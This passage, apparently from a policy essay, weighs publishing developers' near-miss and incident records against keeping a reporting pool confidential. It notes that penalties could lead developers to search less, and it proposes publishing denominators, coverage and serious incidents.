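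Confidentiality also removes public pressure. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on US mines, where fewer people were injured after financial filings had to include each operator's safety record. That is some reason to publish. But near misses are easier to hide than injuries, because a near miss may be recorded only in a log that nobody has to read. If publication brought a penalty for every near miss found, a developer could lower its count by searching less. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each developer's denominators, coverage and serious incidents, and compare rates of lesser near misses inside the pool.
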